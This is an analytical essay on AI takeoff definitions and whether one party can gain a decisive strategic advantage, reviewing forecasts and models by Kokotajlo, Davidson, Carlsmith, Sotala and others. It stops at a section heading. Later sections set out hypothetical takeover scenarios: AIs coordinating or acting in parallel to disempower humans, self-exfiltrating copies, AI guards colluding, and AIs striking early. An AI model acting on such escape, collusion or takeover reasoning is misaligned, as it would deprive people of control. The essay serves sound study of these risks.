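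Tobias Baumann measures takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity. He prefers this to definitions that depend on a moment when AI reaches "human level", because AI will probably surpass people at some things long before others. He also allows for measures of time other than calendar time, such as "economic time", which runs faster when the economy grows faster. Like Bostrom's definition, Baumann's compares AI with humans and doesn't specify whether any AI is ahead of the others, so ten equal companies could raise the AI share just as quickly as one could.

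Eric Drexler expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each better at its own task than any all-purpose system yet is. Since AI research would be one of those tasks, the technology as a whole would improve itself without any single system doing so. This rules out Yudkowsky's lone machine but not a lone owner, because one company could in principle run most of the services. *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Drexler as finding it extremely implausible that the world will face high-level AI before it has seen AI that could be strategically decisive in the hands of ingenious and well-resourced people. On his account, a small group might gain a great deal of power before any machine took off in Yudkowsky's sense.

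Kaj Sotala distinguishes individual from collective takeoff. If ten rival systems advanced at the same pace, that would be a collective takeoff by definition, and if one system pulled ahead of the rest, that would be an individual one. His terms don't specify speed, so an individual takeoff could last twenty years. This makes them more useful than "hard" and "soft" for predicting a lead without also predicting the speed of takeoff.

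LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as ending when an AI is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". The second condition is close to having a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose ten AIs became superintelligent together and each kept the others in check. Under this definition, their takeoff might still not be over, because none of them could control what happened. Someone who uses this definition and then says that takeoff leads to a decisive strategic advantage is mostly repeating the definition.

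### More recent forecasts

On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. In the fast version, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In the slow version, AI can't speed up its own improvement so much until machines also do the physical work of making its hardware, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years.

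She introduces the lead separately. She thinks the first country to develop AGI will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If technology advances by 400 old-style years per calendar year, a six-month lead equals 200 years of progress. At ten old-style years per calendar year, it equals five. If two countries develop AGI at the same time, neither has a lead, however fast technology advances.

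Cotra mentions that the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, uses a different measure, the cognitive capabilities of AI systems. These rise quickly but smoothly over a period when her graph of physical technology is nearly flat and then shoots up. The same takeoff can therefore look smooth to people inside an AI company and abrupt to everyone else, but neither curve measures anyone's lead over a rival.

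Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines intelligence explosions by the growth of a single quantity, the capability of an AI system, *A*. If *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to *A* raised to a power greater than one, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date in the model. Forethought argues that this is harder to achieve than recent models imply, because the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero. In intermediate cases, such as a rate of *A* log *A*, growth gets faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

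The paper lists a lead among the dangers, as an effect of the growth. Forethought expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. The equations show why the gap could widen even if the rival stayed the same number of months behind. Under exponential growth, a follower that trails by one doubling time is always half as capable as the leader. Under *A* log *A*, the follower's capability is a shrinking fraction of the leader's. If it trails by the time log *A* takes to double, it is at 10 when the leader reaches 100, and at 1,000 when the leader reaches a million. But a follower with no time lag equals the leader on every one of these curves, so fast growth can enlarge a lead only if one already exists.

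The table gives the result for each definition. "Rivals" means other AI projects, so a comparison between AI and people does not count.

| Definition | What it measures | Compares rivals? | Lead built in? | Must it be a lead no rival can close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeoff | Clock time from human level to far beyond humanity's combined intellect | No | No | Does not arise |
| Yudkowsky's foom | One system's rise within weeks or hours, far past anything else around | Yes | Yes | No |
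| Hanson's fast growth | How quickly the world economy doubles | No | No | Does not arise |
| Christiano's slow and fast takeoff | Whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | No | No | Does not arise |
| Grace's discontinuity | Years of ordinary progress skipped | No | No | Does not arise |
| Issawiki's discontinuity | One project's AI against everyone else's combined | Yes | Yes | No |
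| Drexler's services | Improvement across many specialised systems | No | No | Does not arise |
| Baumann's soft takeoff | How quickly AI's share of economic activity rises | No | No | Does not arise |
| Sotala's individual takeoff | Whether one system takes off or many do | Yes | Yes | No |
| LessWrong's takeoff | Passage to a superintelligence able to control civilization's fate | Only indirectly | Nearly | Nearly, while the control lasts |
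| Cotra's takeoff | Years of technological progress per calendar year | No | No | Does not arise |
| AI Futures Project's model | Cognitive capabilities of AI systems | No | No | Does not arise |
| Forethought's intelligence explosion | Growth of capability as a function of capability | No | No | Does not arise |
| "Soft", meaning distributed | Whether any project gets far ahead | Yes | No, the definition excludes one | Does not arise |

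No definition gets a plain "yes" in the last column. Even a foom, in Yudkowsky's definition, requires only that one system be far smarter than anything else around. If a rival had its own foom a month later and caught up, the first would still have been a foom. So the claim that a lead is permanent always needs a further argument, for example that the leader would use the month to stop the rival, or would improve too quickly for the rival to catch up.

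### When "soft" means that nobody is ahead

The last row of the table shows a less obvious way for an assumption about leads to enter a forecast, through the definition of "soft takeoff". Yudkowsky uses "hard takeoff" for a takeoff that is both fast and local. If "soft" means "not hard", a takeoff is soft whenever either condition fails. Hanson's economy, doubling every month across many projects, then counts as soft, and Issawiki lists it as "Hansonian slow takeoff". If "soft" instead means both slow and spread over many projects, some takeoffs are neither hard nor soft, such as a very fast one shared by ten companies or a slow one in which a single company stays far ahead for twenty years.

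Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly describes a gradual takeoff as one where, apart from a few big governments and companies, no single agent decides the outcome, which comes from the usual political and economic competition. That is a reasonable guess, but a reader who treats it as part of what "gradual" means will assume, with no reason to check, that a gradual takeoff can't produce a dominant actor.

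Kokotajlo argued in an essay that a soft takeoff could still give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, but he partly changed his mind in a later review of the essay. He came to think that a strong automatic force made such an advantage unlikely to the extent that the takeoff was distributed, and he added that being distributed was "a big part of what it means to be soft".

The remark about the automatic force is a claim about the world, and the parenthesis is about the meaning of "soft". Together they imply that a soft takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, but much of that conclusion follows from the definition of "soft" rather than from anything learned about slow progress. Kokotajlo was careful to write "to the extent that" and "I think", and his claim about the automatic force doesn't depend on the word "soft".

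Without that word, his reasoning needs the further premise that a takeoff lasting years would in fact be spread over many projects. There are decent reasons to expect this, since rivals would have more time to copy, buy or steal what the leader knows, but it could be false. A project that kept its methods secret for ten years while improving steadily would have had a slow takeoff and could still finish with no rival close behind.

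## The view that a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even in a slow takeoff there is at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI will be able to gain a DSA, whether or not it chooses to. Following a remark of Christiano's, he assumed that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who share this picture of a slow takeoff think it rules out a DSA. They agree with Christiano that the leader will always have rivals only slightly behind it, and they expect those rivals to band together.

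### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo began by comparing armies from different years on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier.

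His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he means that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. Small, advanced nations also beat much larger empires. He thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

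He concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent, and if it runs a hundred times faster, 0.3 years (a little under four months) would be enough.

One commenter doubted the German example because the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep a 1939 army moving. This objection weakens the thought experiment more than the forecast, since a real leader would build up its own supplies while it pulled ahead. The commenter's other example, the US invasion of Afghanistan, is harder to answer. Most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion was still a political defeat. Kokotajlo replied that he was not a historian and was unsure what Afghanistan implied for AI. The figures of thirty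 years, three years and 0.3 years are therefore all guesses.

### Whether a hoarder could stay ahead

Kokotajlo then needed to explain how one project could get that far ahead. People had told him that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a small model in which every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can then use more discoveries than any other single project, even if the others together discover far more. Since it also makes progress slightly faster than the runner-up, its stock of secrets grows faster too.

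In the early Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to keep its technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company would do better, because one project leaks far less than a whole economy and the company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. He doesn't expect leaks to speed up nearly as much as research, since they will still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

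The project would also have to cover its costs without selling its best work. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and that its parent company covered the losses. In his scenario, several leading AI companies "go quiet" after huge investments or nationalization. The leading company is a year ahead of the second, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months.

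He then mistakenly equated six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it is 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a thirty-year lead only if progress were at least sixty times faster than in the industrial era, so his scenario works only in the upper part of his own range.

Christiano objected that a project which trades will outgrow one that hoards. Firms let others use their inventions for money, which they spend on inventing more. A firm that refuses to sell has less money than its competitors, so it falls behind in computers and eventually in ideas. If its secret technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over by selling products and would not need to hoard.

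Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run, since investors or a rich parent company could fund a project for a few years. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that any company could afford to wait in an economy growing so quickly, because so much of the world's output would be going into AI research. Kokotajlo came to agree that this was a problem. A backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later, and the project's lead would shrink as its share of research funding fell.

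Wei Dai also suggested that a company could earn money and keep its methods secret by selling only the use of its AI, as Google does with its search engine. Its customers could still use the AI to build competing AIs, as *Paths to singleton* warns. Kokotajlo himself suggested that a government could tax the whole economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as everybody else's income.

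If the hoarder is a government, he and Christiano hardly disagree. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would make this happen sooner. He objected to the idea that a company could do it.

Katja Grace objected that Kokotajlo took his thirty-year figure from the largest countries, which already had a good part of the world's resources, and applied it to AI projects, which are much smaller. She noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. It would have to double about seventeen times to match the world, and most of the puzzle is how it would do that. She also thought it unsurprising that something almost as large as the world could take it over, since everyone on Earth except one person could always do so.

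Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to conquest. Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, and three years later he ruled it. Pizarro then did much the same in Peru. Grace accepted that income and power differ, but she thought income a better guide today, when money buys so much. She also saw no reason to think that AI companies had a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending. She seems right about the thirty-year lead. Even if the Spanish conquests show that a small group can win, they don't show that a small group thirty years ahead would usually win, and Kokotajlo's figure of three years depends on that second claim.

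### The difference between ideas and years

Kokotajlo later reported, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, a mistake he thinks none of the commenters had noticed. An ideas lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

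Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 secret ones. A follower that learns everything published needs three years to have as many ideas as the leader has now. Research then speeds up until the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, and in the meantime the leader extends its lead to 330 ideas. The follower can now learn that many in about four months. The lead has grown by a tenth in ideas but shrunk by almost nine-tenths in time.

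Kokotajlo's 2019 model showed only that the lead in ideas would grow, but his conclusion needed a lead measured in years. With the numbers above, thirty years of progress at the old speed is 3,000 ideas, which the world now finds in three years. The leader still has to be 3,000 ideas ahead to have a DSA, so it is hardly closer with 330 than it was with 300. To keep a three-year lead, it would have to multiply its hoard by ten. Kokotajlo concluded that this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

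The result is different if no project publishes anything. In the review's version of the model, a project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has, so the follower is on the same exponential curve as the leader but started later. If each stock of ideas doubles every three years, a leader with twice the follower's ideas stays exactly three years ahead, although the gap in ideas keeps doubling.

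Kokotajlo compares the two projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A constant clock-time lead would be enough for his argument, because a DSA requires a shorter lead as progress speeds up. A project three years ahead might threaten nobody at first, but have a DSA once progress was ten times faster, although it was still three years ahead.

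Kokotajlo thinks full hoarding is unrealistic. In his more realistic case, the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and supplying 90 percent of the leader's acceleration. The second car then reaches high speed almost as soon as the first, and the time between them shrinks.

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on how many ideas ahead the leader is, not how many years. Kokotajlo thought it might, and that a better model would probably measure the lead in ideas. Historical data would support this if it showed that the lead in years needed for a DSA had fallen as fast as the number of ideas per year had risen, but he had no such data. Counting ideas also treats them as equally valuable, though one sufficiently important secret could give a leader a DSA.

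He still argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a soft takeoff, and that leads of that length are reasonably common in technology today. The correction removed his reason for expecting a project to *keep* such a lead while everyone else speeds up. A slow takeoff and a DSA remain logically compatible, since every project could keep its discoveries secret. But a clock-time lead shrinks faster when more of the progress is public or spread over many projects that learn from one another.

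Kokotajlo thinks the leader might escape this if the takeoff were uneven. If a single corporation did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks it would probably gain a DSA. He gives no calculation, and his claim doesn't follow from the numbers above. Suppose that discovery grows at a constant percentage rate from 100 ideas a year to 1,000 over five years. The world finds about 1,950 ideas in that time. If the leader finds and hides 30 percent of them, its lead grows from 300 to about 890, well short of 3,000. A project with more ideas should find new ones faster, so its share should rise, but 30 percent is still not obviously enough.

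One commenter suggested that technology could speed up far more than the social processes of leaking, spying and copying. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he didn't know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He predicted only that a DSA is "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations.

He also described a way around the objections about small companies. He imagines a corporation using its technology to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, probably after its own AIs have taken over the corporation. This could make the company as powerful as a country, but it wouldn't give that country a lead over others. The company would still need to control a country that was already far enough ahead, or find a way to take over other governments too.

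### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a DSA through the size of its economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could outproduce all the others combined without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

Countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks larger economies could start to grow faster than smaller ones once machines can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers, so its growth would speed up as its economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

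In his simplest model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. If a country starts with output *Y*₀, its output after time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *k* is the same constant for every country. If one country starts 50 percent larger than another, then at today's 3 percent growth it is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead because both countries are on the same curve. When output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the other country and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

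As with the two cars, the clock-time lead stays constant only because the follower gains nothing from the leader. The model also never reaches the point where growth must stop, although Davidson expects technology to have limits.

When countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. A country with 25 percent of world output, such as the United States, therefore could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

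He thinks the United States could pass half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of the world economy once rose eightfold. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about 1 to 3, also rose eightfold, the United States would have about 72 percent of the world total. The same increase would give China, which has about 20 percent now, two-thirds. The footnotes to the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* show that Britain went from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. That rise took four centuries and began before the Industrial Revolution. A country with 1 percent of the world economy also has much more room to multiply its share than one with 25 percent, so the British example is weak evidence that the United States could pass half.

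A bloc has less far to go than a single country. According to the footnotes, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together account for just over 50 percent. Like Bostrom's conspirators, a bloc's members might hold back because they fear that some of them would later do the same to the rest. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its own regions from splitting off.

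Every country depends on trade, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half, and it could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

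The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader. He notes that OpenAI made similar models much easier for others to build just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI would be worth more when combined with other countries' factories, materials and workers. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation there, and most of the new physical technology might end up outside the United States.

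The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run, and its companies would fight the ban. Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a small group that has seized power in a coup, or a bloc that wants to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries, would be most likely to make that effort.

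In the comments on the LessWrong copy, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson overrated copying. He said that if one country were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that the other countries would have AI as well, which could speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but he expected the leader's AI to be much better. Davidson estimated that in the very fast takeoff Kokotajlo had in mind, a six-month lag might be like having a thousand times fewer researchers, who also thought at a quarter of the speed. He granted that a follower might then be too slow to catch up.

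Davidson's concession depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a slower one, a six-month lag would hurt the follower much less, and its AI would be nearly as good at copying as the leader's was at inventing. He also expects rapid improvement in software to run out, so the follower could still catch up if the growth of factories and robots took many years after that. Kokotajlo thinks the software improvement and the industrial growth would overlap, and that the leader would already have more than half of the useful physical economy by the time the others had comparable AI. They disagree about how fast factories can multiply, which nobody can yet measure for machines that build one another.

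*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, studies when a temporary lead of this kind shrinks and when it grows. It models two economic blocs and the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. A bloc with better AI uses it more widely, and the experience from wider use improves the AI. Meanwhile the follower copies and catches up, which narrows the gaps in quality and use.

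With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start is over, the core of the model is two equations. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use:

- *x* changes at the rate β*z* − *ax*
- *z* changes at the rate ρ*x* − *bz*

Here β is how much wider use improves quality, ρ is how much better quality increases use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the follower closes the two gaps. If βρ is larger than *ab*, any lead grows because the gaps widen each other faster than copying closes them; otherwise, the lead fades.

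In Sytsma's scenarios, the same six-month head start can become permanent dominance or disappear, depending on how strong the feedback is. In one scenario, the follower closes both gaps at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the feedbacks, β and ρ, are both 0.9. The product of the feedbacks (0.81) is much larger than the product of the catch-up rates (0.04), so the blocs drift far apart over twenty years, even though no AI improves itself. In another, the catch-up rates are 0.25 and the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1, so the blocs return to parity. Both scenarios also include hardware limits, which don't change the result.

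The first scenario is also a partial answer to Christiano. In it, the leader pulls ahead by using its AI as widely as possible. A secretive project can't do that, but a country could spread AI through its own economy while restricting sales abroad.

But Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the values of β and ρ, and lets both range from 0 to 1 in the simulations. The share of simulations that end in dominance depends on ranges like these, so it isn't an estimate of how likely dominance is. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people stay in control of the AI, so it doesn't cover the machine takeover that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

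Davidson also considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. He estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before its rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He expects doubling to take closer to a year just after AI reaches human level. He later decided that the company's AI would be considerably better than human level by the time it mattered, which makes the plan more plausible, but he would still bet against it. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

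Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because the others could catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country could take no more than a share of space in proportion to its economy, expanding into space would only preserve an existing lead.

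Producing most of the world's output also does not amount to a DSA by definition. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that would probably, at some point, let the country disable its opponents' nuclear forces. This is a further forecast, which he called more speculative. If it is wrong, a country could produce 99 percent of the world's output without having a DSA.

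## The view that the advantage can belong to a group, or to no one

Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Davidson each ask whether one party, such as a machine, a company or a bloc of states, could get far enough ahead to rule everyone else. But several AI systems might be able to disempower humanity together, even if none could do it alone and some were rivals. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) divides decisive strategic advantage into four types, according to how much the AIs would have to coordinate.

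Carlsmith was examining the common claim that people will have to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody in a position to try again. He places that try at the moment when AIs first get a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because the AIs can't take over, but afterwards they are safe only if the AIs choose not to.

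### Carlsmith's four types

Carlsmith uses "DSA" to mean, roughly, the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. An AI has a *unilateral DSA* if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. For example, a single system would have one if it could switch off every other AI and defeat every army.

A set of AIs has a *coordination DSA* if they are able to work together and could take over by doing so. Suppose four AIs each run the armed forces of a different country. None could beat the other three, but the four together could beat any humans who resisted, and they can plan together in secret. Humans lose their power only if every AI the plan needs decides to take part and they then carry it out together.

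A set of AIs has a *short-term correlation DSA* if harmful power-seeking by all of them within a fairly short period, even without coordination, would cause nearly all humans to lose their power. Suppose fifty AIs at unrelated companies copy themselves onto outside computers in the same week, and each starts gathering money and machines. Engineers could track down two or three but not fifty. The disaster requires all fifty to make similar choices at about the same time, though none needs to know about the others.

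A *long-term correlation DSA* is the same except that the period is long. For example, one AI escapes in one country, another escapes elsewhere six months later, and so on for years. Humans have more time to deal with each escape before the next, so the disaster also requires them to miss or fail to undo the earlier losses.

Carlsmith's way of counting agents affects how he classifies a takeover. He treats copies of an AI as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome for the world. If each copy cares only about what happens to itself, they are separate agents, and so are AIs from different laboratories that happen to have similar goals. A million copies of one model could therefore have a unilateral DSA or a coordination DSA, depending on their goals. He also thinks there may be no exact moment when an AI gets a DSA, because each new system might have only a somewhat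 better chance of success than the last.

A unilateral DSA is a coordination DSA with only one AI in the set. A set of several AIs can have one type of DSA without another. Some AIs might win only by coordinating their attacks. Others might do enough damage by acting separately but be unable to plan together.

The danger from the correlation types depends on how likely many separate choices are to coincide. Suppose ten AIs must all seek power in the same month, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a war raises each AI's chance to 90 percent that month, the chance that all ten do rises to about 35 percent. If they can instead act at any time within two years, at 10 percent a month each, the chance that all ten will have tried is about 44 percent, although people would then have two years to catch them.

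Carlsmith gives several reasons why the choices might coincide. A war or a natural disaster could make takeover easier for many AIs at once. One AI's takeover attempt could cause similar disruption, or persuade others to join in for a share of the gains. Joining in this way is close to coordination, though the AIs don't need to communicate beforehand. One of his readers added that practically any outside event could serve as a signal, if enough AIs started seeking power as soon as they noticed it.

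He thinks a short-term correlation DSA is harder to prevent than a coordination DSA, because cutting the AIs' lines of communication doesn't help. A long-term correlation DSA is easier to prevent than a short-term one because people have time to notice and correct what goes wrong.

### When the guards are also AIs

Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no AI gets a unilateral DSA, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist each one. But much of this strength may have to come from other AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender. People might also need a second AI to check on an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand, and an AI-run army to hold off another AI-run army.

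Suppose AI agent A would take over the world if agents B, C and D didn't restrain it. While they restrain it, nobody has a unilateral DSA. But the four AIs now hold most of the power, and they could take over if they joined forces. Using B, C and D to prevent A from having a DSA has helped give the four of them a DSA as a group.

Carlsmith says that this last step doesn't strictly follow, because a coordination DSA requires the AIs to be *able* to coordinate. B, C and D might be able to restrain A without having a private channel for conspiring with it. The assumption does imply that the group is strong enough to win, since A could win if the others stood aside. But they would all have to stand aside, and whether they could agree to do so depends on how people have set them up. Carlsmith therefore thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only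 somewhat better than humans, but he expects it to be difficult with highly superintelligent AIs, especially where humans can't follow what they are doing.

The assumption that only AI agents can restrain A could also be false. AI programs that aren't agents, or ordinary technology whose workings humans can verify, might do some of the work. Humans can do some of it themselves, and defence might be much easier than attack. Carlsmith thinks these possibilities are real but still finds the dependence on AI agents "worryingly hard to avoid".

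A reader of the post doubted that anyone can reason about future agents in this way. The reader argued that people decades ago might have thought an AI in every phone could easily take control of the world, yet nobody worries that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will coordinate to send everyone to the wrong grocery store. Someone replied that Siri can't coordinate in any threatening way, but granted that by the time AIs can, people may understand them well enough not to worry. If so, the group would still have a DSA but might never use it.

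### Advantage over humanity and advantage over everyone

Bostrom measures a DSA against every other actor, since its holder must be able to dominate the whole world. Carlsmith's general definition measures it against humanity. Because of this difference alone, a DSA in Carlsmith's sense doesn't require a single dominant actor.

Suppose two empires could each conquer an island whose people have only fishing boats, but neither empire could defeat the other. Each has a decisive advantage over the islanders, and there are still two empires. Now replace the islanders with humanity and the empires with two AIs. If a DSA is an advantage over humanity, both AIs have one, and the world may stay divided between them for good. If a DSA is the ability to dominate everyone, neither has one. The AIs are exactly as strong in both descriptions. (Whether two rivals could each have a DSA against the other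 is a separate question.)

Carlsmith's unilateral type is closer to Bostrom's meaning, because the AI must be able to take over the world without help, which would normally include overcoming any AI that resisted. The two definitions differ when there are several AIs. Bostrom also allows a coalition to hold a DSA, but he expects a singleton only if the coalition acts as one. Carlsmith's four AIs could drive out the humans together and then spend centuries fighting each other.

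Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) had already described ways in which "AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans". In one, AIs make up a growing part of the economy, which gives people ever more reason to turn control over to them. The plural "AIs" allows for any number of competing AIs at the end.

So a multipolar outcome isn't necessarily safe for humans. A world might contain ten superintelligent powers, none able to impose its will on the others, and no human with any say in what they do. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a collective foom. Someone concerned only with human survival would naturally measure advantage over humanity, but such an advantage doesn't show that one actor will end up in charge.

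### Whether uncoordinated AIs hold anything

In the correlation types, the AIs may not know that the others exist. It is then unclear who has the advantage.

One answer is that nobody holds a correlation DSA, because a holder must be able to use its advantage, and AIs that can't contact one another can't decide to use their combined strength. A bank might fail if a third of its depositors withdrew their money on the same day. Depositors who have never met still have no power over the bank, because none of them can make the others withdraw and they can't threaten the manager together. The bank is only fragile, and a correlation DSA would likewise be a fact about how much trouble humanity could survive at once. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that he is stretching the term, since uncoordinated AIs won't necessarily be following a coherent strategy.

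The other answer is that the AIs hold the advantage as a group, whether they know it or not. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared them to humans from the chimpanzees' point of view. No individual human took over the world, and humans never all agreed to subdue the other species, yet humans have most of the power. An audience member objected that humans never rose up against chimpanzees in a single event. Carlsmith agreed and said the analogy had many limitations. He meant it to show only that AIs could fight, trade and form alliances among themselves and still shut humans out.

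Bostrom lets even a shared moral code count as a singleton, but that doesn't support this answer. The followers of his moral code coordinate by favouring one another and punishing cheats, which AIs that have never heard of one another don't do.

If the word keeps Bostrom's meaning, the first answer is better. Bostrom goes on to ask whether the holder will use its advantage and what it will do afterwards, and neither question makes sense without a holder. Carlsmith's wider meaning is still reasonable for his purpose, which is to find the point at which human safety starts to depend on what AIs choose. Fifty unconnected AIs could bring humanity to that point as surely as one could. But an advantage in this wider sense doesn't imply that anyone is about to rule the world.

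### Catastrophe without a DSA

An AI could also do enormous harm without being able to take control. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduces the term *major strategic advantage* (MSA) for technological or other advantages great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A risk is catastrophic, in his sense, if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause at least ten million deaths. An AI that could destroy most of civilization, but only by destroying itself as well, would have an MSA but no DSA.

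Several parties can have a major strategic advantage (MSA) at once. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. By that reasoning, several governments arguably have an MSA already, yet the world isn't unipolar in Bostrom's sense.

An MSA doesn't require a completed takeoff either. Sotala calls the abilities that would let an AI do major damage "crucial capabilities", and focuses on manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI might be good enough at one of these long before it was better than humans at everything. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences, so a level of skill in biological warfare that would be catastrophic now might not be if countries prepared for it.

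In Sotala's account, rivals can also give an AI a reason to strike before it has a DSA, whereas in the usual story it has no such reason. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each get a DSA if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is small. An AI that cares only about succeeding should act now if its chance is 5 percent now and would be 1 percent next year.

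In a scenario that he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs of modest ability reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some AIs might turn against their makers just to gain some independence or to stop a stronger AI from winning, rather than to take over the world. So competition that makes a DSA harder to get can also make an attack come sooner.

Sotala adds that a disaster on this scale might weaken the world's institutions, and another AI project might then fail even more badly. An MSA could therefore lead to human extinction without anyone ever having a DSA. How often this would happen depends on how well institutions recover, which the definition does not settle.

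### Losing control when nobody takes it

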